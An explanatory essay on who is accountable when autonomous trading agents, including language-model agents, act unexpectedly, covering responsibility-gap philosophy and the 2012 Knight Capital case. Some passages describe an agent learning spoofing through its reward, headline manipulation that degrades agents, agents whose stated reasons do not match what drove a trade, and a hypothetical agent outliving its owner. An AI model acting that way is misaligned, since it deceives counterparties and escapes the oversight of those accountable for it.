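# Who is accountable when autonomous trading agents act in ways their programmers did not anticipate

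## Trading agents, their makers, and the ways they surprise them

An autonomous trading agent is a computer program that chooses and places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. By 2016, automated algorithms managed more than half of the trading volume in US shares (Kumar, *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, 2016). The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, examined four large firms that trade with their own money and found that 80 to 100 percent of their algorithms for heavily traded products relied on machine learning (AFM, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, 2023). Agents are now available to the public too. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the US broker Robinhood opened agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers in September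 2026.

Trading agents usually do roughly what their makers intended. Occasionally one buys at a price no reasonable person would pay, or finds a way of making money that turns out to be illegal. Does failing to expect this excuse the people who built the agent, or the people who ran it? How far must a designer provide for situations nobody has yet seen? What could a regulator have found out about the agent before it traded? A programmer might have a good excuse for a surprise that no test would have revealed, while the firm that ran the agent still has to pay for the damage.

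### How an order reaches the market

Someone who wants to buy shares sends an order to a broker, a firm with access to the markets, and the broker decides where to send it next. *Executing an Order*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists the options. The broker may send the order to an exchange, to an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell a stock at publicly quoted prices. It may also fill the order from shares it already owns.

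Orders come in a few standard forms. A limit order trades only at a set price or a better one. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. In an example from the SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, an investor places a market order for 1,000 shares when the price is $3.00. Too few shares are on offer at that price, so half of the order trades at $3.00 and the other half at a higher price.

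An exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in an order book, which lists offers to buy from the highest price down and offers to sell from the lowest price up. Among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The highest offer to buy, the bid, is $24.062, and the lowest offer to sell, the ask, is $24.069. An order then arrives to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. It buys the 1,700 shares on offer at or below that limit, starting with the cheapest and paying the sellers' prices. The order for the remaining 300 shares goes into the book as the new best bid. A market order has no price limit, so in a nearly empty book it can trade at a price far from what anyone believes the share is worth.

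An investor can hand a small decision to a machine without owning an agent. A stop order to sell, for example, becomes a market order when the price falls to a chosen level. It is about the simplest trading program possible, with one condition and one action, but it can still surprise its owner because the chosen level triggers the sale without guaranteeing the price. EU law sets a higher threshold for algorithmic trading. Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a program determines features of an order such as its timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, call a system autonomous only if someone has delegated authority to it, in addition to its being able to use trading tools. Robinhood's agents may or may not meet that standard, depending on whether customers choose to approve each transaction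 or let the agent trade without approval.

### Three ways to build an agent

The oldest design is a set of fixed rules. Kumar gives an example: if a stock trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another, buy in the first, sell in the second and keep the $2. The programmer writes down every condition, and the program is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Financial supervision developed around programs like this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the existing rules. The first is that the logic of a decision is written down where someone can inspect it. The second is that the system's only memory is the firm's book of positions, which the firm reconciles every day. The third is that a validated version will keep responding to the same inputs in the same way until someone makes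 a controlled change. Even a program that meets these assumptions can surprise its programmers, because a person can know every line of a long program and still not foresee how the lines will interact.

In reinforcement learning, the programmer specifies what the program can observe, which actions it may take and how to score the results, but doesn't write the strategy. The program then goes through many rounds of trial and error while an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. A typical exercise is to sell a large block of shares without driving down the price. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) trains an agent to split such a block between order types, and to cancel and replace orders as it goes, in a simulated market where other programs react to its actions. The resulting strategy is a large set of numbers that nobody can read the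 way they would read a rule.

It is hard to tell how many such agents trade live, partly because firms keep their methods secret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that an often-cited study from 2006 trained and tested its selling strategies on a year and a half of historical Nasdaq data, without deploying them live. The Dutch firms' models only predict, continuously, what an instrument is worth, and the firms' algorithms change or cancel orders based on those predictions. Although the predictions are learned, the algorithms that act on them may still follow rules that a person wrote.

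Language-model agents are the newest design. Ordinary software combines prices, holdings and the owner's instructions into a text and passes it to a large language model. The model returns an action from a fixed menu and a written reason, and the software sends the order and repeats the process. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, recorded two fleets of these agents that their laboratory ran in cryptocurrency markets. In the first, agents traded users' real money through 3,505 accounts for 21 days, and each agent had to buy, sell or observe roughly every five minutes. The second fleet traded mostly pretend money at live prices.

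Ren and colleagues argue that these agents break all three of the old assumptions. An agent's stated reason may not be what drove the trade. Its memory persists between sessions and shapes later orders. The same inputs may not produce the same decision, and the company that supplies the model can update it while the agent is in use. Evidence from the two fleets supports much of this. Barton and colleagues replayed identical market situations three times and made the models pick a trade each time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its pick in 35 percent of the situations, and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen did so in 90 to 95 percent. The changes had no measurable cost, and more than one trade could satisfy the loosely worded strategies. In a stranger case involving memory, one agent took 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that no longer existed, and its written reasons still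 cited the deleted text three weeks later.

### The people in the chain

At a traditional trading firm, most of the relevant people work in the same building. The firm employs the programmers and is also the deployer, the party that puts the agent to work with money behind it. The regulator and the counterparty are outside the firm. The counterparty takes the other side of a trade and usually has no idea what sort of program it is trading with. European regulators place the duty on the firm. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports the position of ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, that a firm engaging in algorithmic trading is "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the requirements, even when it uses someone else's algorithm. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) adds that using self-learning models does not reduce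 this responsibility.

With a consumer agent, the roles are split among several parties. OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model. Robinhood provides the service around it and, as broker, handles the orders. The customer picks a model, types instructions in plain English and puts up the money. That makes the customer a kind of deployer, but one without a trading firm's staff or knowledge. Roberts reports that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not giving financial advice, and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like acting on those of a friend or the internet.

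Accountability also depends on who shaped the behaviour. Barton and colleagues conclude that the software around the model influenced agents more than anything in the strategy text did. Their software showed each agent a short list that included the three fastest-rising assets, and agents bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. When they compared three leading models, they could not distinguish the quality of the decisions. So whoever decided what the agent was shown may have had a good deal to do with a bad trade, even if the model's supplier had little. This evidence comes from one laboratory's crypto platforms and may not apply to a broker that sells ordinary shares.

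### Where surprises come from

The most familiar source of surprise is a bug, which makes a program do something its author did not intend. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to cancel its unfilled orders at the end of the day but types the wrong command, and the agent sends them all again. Something similar happened in Barton's second fleet, where a quota error left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without their protective exit orders over one 48-hour period.

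A program can also work as intended but meet a situation its designer did not anticipate. Imagine an agent that trades a currency whose value the central bank holds steady. It buys whenever the price dips by one percent, because the price has always recovered. Then the bank stops supporting the currency, the price falls by a fifth, and the agent buys all the way down. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, treats this exposure as part of autonomy, which he takes to mean applying programmed and learned models to circumstances that may be unanticipated. Other people can also create those circumstances on purpose. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which altering headlines on a single day, using look-alike letters and hidden text, cut trading programs' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by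 up to 17.70.

Agents that learn can surprise their programmers in a different way. An agent whose training score is its profit might, after millions of rounds, learn to place a large buy order, wait for the price to rise, sell, and cancel the buy order. A human trader who did this deliberately would be spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. Nobody programmed the agent to do this, so there is no faulty line of code to find, and the agent is scoring very well. But the programmer did control the score, the permitted actions and the market in which the agent practised.

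Finally, a surprise may come from the interaction of many agents. Suppose a hundred firms each run an agent that sells when the price has dropped three percent. Each firm has tested its own agent and found it prudent. One large sale sets off the first few agents, their selling sets off the rest, and the price collapses within minutes. The AFM describes models amplifying one another until they create "outcomes that no single participant can foresee or control". In Barton's first fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour, but those agents all ran on one model and had only twelve tokens to choose from. An individual owner could not have foreseen the rush, but the platform's operator was much better placed to expect something like it.

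### Unanticipated, unforeseeable, unpredictable

"Nobody saw it coming" can mean several things. An agent's conduct is unanticipated if its programmer did not expect it, and unforeseeable if a reasonable person in the programmer's position would not have expected it either. A careless programmer can therefore fail to anticipate conduct that was foreseeable. Predictability is how well anyone could forecast the conduct from what is known before the agent runs.

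An agent's action can be unpredictable, unanticipated or unforeseeable without being all three. A program that flips a coin to decide whether to buy or sell is unpredictable from one order to the next, yet its author has anticipated everything it can do. When a programmer forgets that the exchange closes early on Christmas Eve, the result is unanticipated, even though it was both foreseeable and predictable.

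The crypto fleets add a complication, because the same agents can be erratic in one respect and consistent in another. The models changed their picks from one replay to the next, but in the second fleet median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money put up for it, was five to one in both calm and volatile markets. One combination of settings, frequent trading by agents told to chase rising prices, covered about 11 percent of positions but accounted for 62 percent of the liquidations, in which a position is closed by force because its losses have eaten up the collateral. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, but an owner who chose those settings could quite easily have guessed that some trade would fail, even if they could hardly have said which one. Whether a loss was foreseeable therefore depends a great deal on how broadly one describes it.

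### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The terms for what people owe after a trading agent surprises them are not well settled. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The paper also repeats an example in which someone helps cause an outcome without being accountable for it. Two people meet on a bus because a third passenger left the seat between them empty, and they later marry. The marriage is in a sense the passenger's responsibility, but nobody would call the passenger to account for it. A programmer is always among the causes of what a program does, so that fact alone does little to settle whether the programmer is accountable.

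Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. It usually depends on what someone knew and could control, so surprise matters a great deal. For the same reason, some philosophers think learning machines create a "responsibility gap", where harm calls for someone to be responsible but nobody fittingly is. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Cranefield and Oren adopt an account from public administration research in which one party reports on its conduct, another questions it, and a judgment follows, perhaps with a sanction. Remedies can include correcting the error, compensating those who lost out and changing procedures to prevent a repeat. A firm can owe all of this even when no individual in it deserves blame.

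Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished. Many US securities offences require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness, but a firm can break other rules simply by lacking adequate controls. The SEC used a rule of this kind against the broker Knight Capital after old code, accidentally set running, flooded the market with orders in 2012.

An engineer may test a program with great care and still miss an error that every reviewer also misses. The engineer is perhaps blameless, but the firm still has to explain itself to the regulator and may have to compensate the counterparty. Someone who releases an agent hoping it will find a dishonest way to make money has done something blameworthy, but may owe nobody money if the agent never finds one.

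## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

The best-known case for excusing everyone comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The paper's main examples are a Mars rover, an elevator, a cancer-screening program and a robot dog, but the argument carries over easily to an agent that has learned how to trade:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires knowing the relevant facts.
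2. A machine that learns acts on rules that its programmer didn't write and can't fully predict.
3. So neither the programmer nor the operator has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

### How the programmer loses control

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. Someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In some accidents, nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a rover across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, so society bears the loss. Matthias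 claims that learning machines will cause more and more harm of this kind.

The programmer's control shrinks in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect it and fix any error, but someone who trains a neural network can find out what it does only by testing it. With reinforcement learning, the machine may keep experimenting after it enters service, and the programmer has to permit mistakes because the machine improves by making them. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, badly damaging a business deal. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waits will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Human supervisors can't always step in, because some machines work too fast for them or have better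 information than they do.

Much of the argument depends on how much control is enough for responsibility. Matthias considers the reply that makers know how their machines behave statistically, and rejects it on the grounds that statistics are no guarantee against a mistake, even if 97 percent of elevators run within one percent of their best performance. But people rarely ask for a guarantee. A drug company can't say which patients will react badly to a medicine, yet we expect it to know roughly how many will and to take that into account before selling it. A programmer who knows that an agent trades at silly prices about one day in five hundred is in much the same position.

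Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the paper, so an excuse from blame seems to cancel the duty to pay as well. The argument fits some trading agents better than others. The share-selling agent in the previous section learned in a simulated market. A programmer can freeze an agent like that before release and test the exact version that will trade, although the market may still behave in new ways. A person has to make a separate decision to let the agent keep learning with real money.

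### Killer robots and the wish to punish

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons. He asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, when nothing has malfunctioned and the aircraft's software had all the relevant information. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. If the weapon really learns and chooses for itself, he argues, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

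Sparrow thinks it also becomes unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible once the weapon is truly choosing its own targets, even though officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

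That last premise applies specifically to war. Few people would say that trading shares is wrong unless we can blame somebody for every loss. Sparrow also concedes that if "autonomous" means only "unpredictable", the comparison with artillery may be close enough, in which case the officer remains responsible. Today's trading agents are certainly unpredictable in some respects, but it is much harder to show that they choose in the richer sense that Sparrow's argument depends on. On Sparrow's own terms, then, the firm that deploys one looks a lot like the officer who uses artillery.

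*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) distinguishes two things that victims want, compensation and punishment. Danaher thinks the law can arrange compensation fairly easily, either by making firms pay without proof of fault or by setting up a common fund. For punishment, Danaher cites psychological evidence that people want it to match how blameworthy someone was, and care about this more than about deterrence. But only someone who intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent, deserves to suffer for it, and the makers of a learning machine may have been none of these. Any blame may also be spread thinly over a large team. So people look for a culprit and can't find one who deserves the punishment they want. One of Danaher's examples is the 2008 financial crisis, after which many people were not content with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

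A believer in retribution could answer that nothing has gone wrong, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but worries about whom people will blame when they still want to punish someone. They could choose a scapegoat, such as the junior programmer whose name is on the last change to the code, or they could blame the machine. Danaher reports a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous. A firm that wanted to avoid blame would then have a reason to exaggerate how independent its agent is.

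### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The most direct reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to switch the machine on. A drunk driver may be physically unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for drinking and then getting into the car. Philosophers call this tracing: the blame for an outcome that someone couldn't foresee or control at the time comes from an earlier blameworthy choice. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) uses a strong form of this idea, holding that Sparrow's officer still had control, and so can still be to blame, because the officer could have left the weapon switched off. Johnson and Noorman make the point more generally in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). They argue that if we ever have machines that nobody can fairly answer for, it will be because people decided to deploy them without knowing how they would behave, not because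 the technology is complex.

This reply is especially strong in finance. A trading firm doesn't have to run an agent on any given day, and it keeps the profit when the agent does well. It can also limit what the agent does without predicting it, whereas Matthias mostly treats control as a matter of knowing what the machine will do. A pre-trade control automatically blocks orders that breach a set limit before they reach the market, so it can stop a million-share order whatever led the agent to send it.

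Limits don't catch everything, because an agent could learn to mislead other traders with small orders that all pass the checks. In *Editor's Introduction*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge present an article by Wellman and Rajan on trading agents and observe that it is unclear what would count as intention in such a case.

Blame depends on knowledge as well as choice. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) holds that a person is blameworthy only if they knew, or should have known, that their action could lead to the harm. The officer's choice to activate the weapon meets the requirement of control, but it doesn't establish what the officer knew or should have known.

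Ignorance is culpable when someone should have known and didn't. Goetze describes two accounts of culpable ignorance. According to Michael Zimmerman, ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. A programmer who deletes a tester's report unread, knowing they ought to read it, is culpable for not knowing what it said, but a programmer who forgot about the report is not. On George Sher's account, a person can be responsible without ever having been aware of acting wrongly, if their own beliefs, desires and dispositions caused the ignorance. The forgetful programmer may therefore be to blame, perhaps because they never cared much about other people's money. Zimmerman's account is hard to reconcile with how we usually treat carelessness, since careless people seldom think they are doing something wrong.

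Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argue that the standards of negligence and recklessness already cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. This is plausible, because neither standard normally requires a programmer, or anyone else, to foresee the details of the harm. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can be negligent or reckless without knowing which child will pick it up.

This argument can be taken too far, because "something might go wrong" is true of every machine. Danaher objects to calling people reckless simply for creating a machine that could do harm, since we don't do this with other useful devices that people misuse. A fairer test might be whether the programmer could have known from the description of the risk what precautions to take. A programmer warned that an agent may sell into an empty market could add a price limit, while one warned only that it may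 surprise them could at most set a general cap on losses and perhaps start slowly with little money. Courts decide in their own ways how specific foresight must be, and these needn't match a moral test.

Tracing fails when the earlier choice was reasonable. Suppose a firm tests an agent thoroughly, caps its orders, tells clients about the remaining risks and has good evidence that it will make fewer costly mistakes than the human traders it replaces. The agent then loses a client's money in a way nobody had imagined. We can trace the loss back to the decision to release the agent, but nobody was at fault in making that decision. Matthias is right about this case. But such cases are a much smaller class than "actions of learning machines", because they involve only agents whose makers and deployers took proper care. They also look quite similar to the case of the rover in the sandstorm, which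 Matthias was content to call an accident.

### Is there a gap at all?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts philosophers into fatalists such as Matthias, who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty. Several constructive proposals fall between these two positions.

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) goes further than most and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine, and that much of it is forward-looking. When an agent makes a terrible trade, we can demand an explanation from the people behind it, insist that they correct it and watch whether they do better, all without deciding what anyone foresaw. This describes well what usually matters most after a trading accident.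 But it still leaves nobody to blame if the programmer was blameless.

Kiener (2025) defends almost the reverse of Matthias's view, arguing that AI gives us too many responsible people and that the difficulty is how to deal with them all. For a consumer trading agent, the candidates would include the model's supplier, the broker and the customer. Ordinary people may already think this way, since *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh in which they distributed responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. Kiener's claim is more plausible for a duty to explain than for blame, because ten people can each owe an account of what they did even if none of them did anything wrong.

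*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026), written after reports of AI agents escaping containment, proposes a "Downstream Principle" for assigning responsibility when there are many candidates. Whoever receives something and decides to use it is responsible for that decision. If a language model suggests a foolish trade, the company whose software accepted the suggestion and sent the order is responsible for doing so, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. Burgess allows that negligent policies can shift the balance of blame. The principle suits a trading firm, which can check a model's suggestions and refuse them, but it seems harsh on a retail customer, who comes last in the chain and probably understands the least about it.

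Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the supposed gap into four. A culpability gap, the kind Matthias mainly had in mind, means nobody is a fair target of blame. A moral accountability gap means people can't explain to one another why something happened, and a public accountability gap means citizens can't get such an explanation from institutions. An active responsibility gap means the people who build and run a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't fulfil it.

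Explaining a bad trade is different from establishing who is to blame for it. A firm that records everything an agent saw and did may be able to explain the trade even though nobody is to blame. Another firm may have no idea why its agent placed an order, even though someone who skipped every safety check is clearly at fault.

A more practical gap arises when no owner can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then causes harm. The paper mentions market manipulation among the harms an agent might do, and suggests giving such agents a limited legal status so that a court could seize their money. Maritime law similarly lets a court arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach. Such a status would give victims a source of compensation but still leave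 no one to blame. Extending it to agents that have owners would be risky, because an owner could keep the profits elsewhere and leave the agent's account empty.

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist and aren't troubled by them. Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some are welcome, because people sometimes face choices in which every option seriously wrongs someone, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare them a heavy burden. During a crash, for example, a broker might have to decide whose positions to close first. The idea is attractive if the broker would otherwise agonise over a choice with no good option, but much less so if the broker simply prefers not to be held responsible. A client who has just lost their savings can't easily tell which of these is the broker's reason for using the machine.

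Peter Königs has argued that responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it ought to bother us. Champagne may be right, but this may only show that "gap" is the wrong word for a blameless accident. It is hard to say what is missing if the victims have their money back and an honest explanation.

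### Owing something without being to blame

An excuse removes blame, while mitigation only reduces it. A programmer who could not have known about a fault has an excuse. A programmer who should have run a test, but whose manager had halved the time available, has only mitigation. A duty to repair the harm can remain in either case. A guest who trips on a loose stair and breaks a vase isn't to blame, but most guests would apologise and help clear up the pieces.

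Goetze borrows a much graver example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A sober, alert and careful lorry driver runs over a child who dashes into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but we would find it disturbing if the driver felt only what a passer-by would feel. Williams called the appropriate feeling "agent-regret", which is regret at having been the one who did it, usually accompanied by a wish to make amends.

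Now imagine another driver, just as careful, who takes the same road on a day when no child runs out. We feel very differently about the two drivers. This is the puzzle of moral luck, where things that nobody controlled seem to affect how we judge people. One sensible response is that luck changes what people owe but not what they deserve. If two programmers skip the same test and only one programmer's agent meets a bad market, both were equally careless, but only that programmer owes a client an apology.

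Goetze bases a theory of responsibility for computer systems on cases such as parents' responsibility for their children. When a child angrily pours gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents apologise and clean up, although they didn't pour it. Their past choices helped to shape the child, so it is unclear exactly where their agency stops. Goetze calls this "moral entanglement". Programmers choose the training data, design the reward and decide when training is complete, so they are entangled with whatever the system goes on to do. Even if nobody is to blame for the harm, those who built the system should apologise, explain what happened, help to compensate the victims and fix the problem.

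Goetze makes the strength of this duty depend on how important the connection is to a person's identity. A programmer who regards the work as just a job would then seem to owe less than a devoted colleague, which is surely backwards. Goetze also appeals to the professional duties of people who build computer systems, which works better here because those duties don't depend on how someone feels about the job. A salaried programmer also probably couldn't repay a large trading loss. The firm usually can, and its choices are at least as entangled with the agent as the programmer's.

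Kiener has also suggested that people can voluntarily take on responsibility for a harm by declaring that they will answer for it, much as they can give permission by saying so. A head of trading who tells a client "I'll answer for this" takes on a duty to explain that may not have existed before. The weakness is that the head of trading can choose to say nothing. Under Kiener's idea of strict answerability, people must answer for causing any harm of a kind they had an obligation to guard against, even if they were not at fault and did not volunteer.

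### Three programmers and one loss

Ruth, Tomas and Nell work at different firms, and each has trained an agent to sell large blocks of shares for clients. One afternoon each agent sells 400,000 shares at about $15 when they are worth about $20, and its client loses $2 million. None of the programmers wanted this.

Ruth was trying to meet a deadline, so she skipped her firm's overnight simulation of a market with very few buyers. The simulation would have shown the agent dumping shares at any price as the close approached, because she had penalised it heavily for leaving an order unfinished. The loss surprised Ruth, but she has no excuse, since we can trace it to the test she didn't run. If her manager set an impossible deadline, she is less to blame and the manager deserves some of the blame. On Zimmerman's account, we would also have to ask whether Ruth knew at the time that skipping the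 test was wrong, but on Sher's we wouldn't.

Suppose instead that the simulation would have missed the problem. We can still blame Ruth for being careless, but her carelessness made no difference to the loss.

Tomas tested the agent well. He simulated several crashes, fed it missing and frozen prices, asked a colleague to try to break it, and added a check that refused any sale far below the market price. On the day, the exchange's price feed and the backup both supplied prices that were wrong but believable, so the check compared each sale with a false figure. Bad data is a well-known hazard, and Tomas had taken it seriously, but nothing he knew pointed to this version of it, so he has a full excuse. If learning machines ever leave a gap in blame, it looks roughly like this, though even here the faulty data did as much to create the gap as the learning did. It would be a little odd if Tomas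 felt nothing about what happened, and he should still help to find out why it happened, tell the client the truth and repair the check.

Nell had read that agents with this kind of training sometimes sell at any price when buyers disappear. She guessed that hers might do it once in several years, and she released it. Surprise can't excuse her, because only the timing surprised her. She needs a justification, meaning a good reason for taking the risk. If she told the client about the risk, the client accepted it in return for lower fees, and a stricter price limit would have blocked a great many good sales, then she did nothing wrong and is less to blame than Ruth, even though Ruth knew less. But if a sensible limit would have taken an hour to add, and Nell kept quiet because the client might have left, then she was reckless with someone else's money and is more to blame than Ruth.

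Each client has lost $2 million. If Nell's client knowingly took the risk in exchange for lower fees, that client has a weak claim to get the money back. The others have a reasonable claim on the firms that deployed the agents. Tomas's client has this claim too, even though the programmer was careful.

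## Knight Capital, 2012: a firm answers for code nobody meant to run

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Matthias's argument about learning machines doesn't apply, since people had written every line of the program and it ran exactly as written. It would still have been hard to say which person was to blame, but the regulator didn't have to identify one.

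### How the old code came back

Knight handled about ten percent of all trading in listed US shares. Many of its orders went through a router called SMARS, which took a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill it. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the accident to an old feature of SMARS called Power Peg.

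Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the code once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if switched on, no matter how many shares it had already traded.

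In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code for SMARS and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe as long as every server had the new code. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

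Knight still had time to catch the mistake. At about 8:01 on 1 August, its systems began sending a group of staff automatic emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

When orders for the new programme came in, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but didn't send that information to SMARS.

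Knight's technology staff looked for the problem while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That left Power Peg on those servers too, where the flag now switched it on.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy later. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Because of Knight's orders, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

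### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's main charge concerned Knight's controls, and it would have applied whatever had gone wrong with the code. The SEC brought it under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it had adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to the exchanges and was now enforcing for the first time (SEC, 2013). The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. These must include automatic checks to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, and checks for orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The firm must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

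Knight had several controls, but they couldn't stop SMARS. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but didn't compare what came out with what had gone in. Its price limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. The firm's main risk monitor relied on a person watching a screen that didn't display the limits, so that person had to know them already. At busy times, the screen's figures were late and inaccurate.

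These weaknesses would have made orders caused by an extra typed zero or a failed data feed just as hard for Knight to stop as the ones from Power Peg. So the SEC didn't have to show that anyone could have predicted how a missed server, a reused flag and a misplaced counter would combine. The Market Access Rule in effect covers a much broader danger, that a broker's systems will sooner or later send orders they shouldn't.

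The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, more than a year before the accident. Knight would therefore have been in breach even if the technician had remembered the eighth server and prevented the accident.

The SEC also listed some narrower precautions. A second person could have checked the servers, someone could have monitored the emails, or Knight could have retested Power Peg in 2005. Each would have cost Knight little, which matters a good deal in negligence law.

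The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule "willfully". In US securities law, this means only that a person knows what they are doing, whether or not they know that it breaks a rule. It is a much weaker requirement than scienter, and the finding does not imply that anyone wanted the chaos. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

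### Is this fair to the firm?

An obvious objection is that this judgment relies on hindsight. After any disaster, it is easy to name a control that would have prevented it, and a requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" can become a requirement that they would have worked. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and judged them good enough.

I don't think this helps Knight much. The assessment mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That was a fairly obvious possibility to consider, since SMARS handled at least one percent of all trading in listed US shares. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm evidently knew how to build such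 controls.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, after a weekend test of its disaster recovery plans, one of its desks kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems might send bad orders for other reasons.

Suppose a firm more careful than Knight has a second person check every installation and has a working limit on its total positions. A bug makes its agent buy slightly too many shares in each of 500 companies, staying just inside every limit, and the firm loses $3 million. It may not have broken the Market Access Rule, because its controls were reasonable, but it would normally still bear the loss, since it made the trades. A firm can therefore be held accountable for unexpected trades in two ways, by absorbing its own losses and by paying a penalty for poor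 controls, and only the penalty depends on how careful it was. Knight bore both, and its trading loss was about 38 times its penalty.

Knight's penalty went to the US Treasury, and the SEC's order included no compensation for traders who had got worse prices.

### The people who wrote and installed the code

The SEC charged only the firm. The order refers to "one of Knight's technicians" without naming the person, and it doesn't identify who left Power Peg on the servers, who moved the counter or who decided to reuse the flag.

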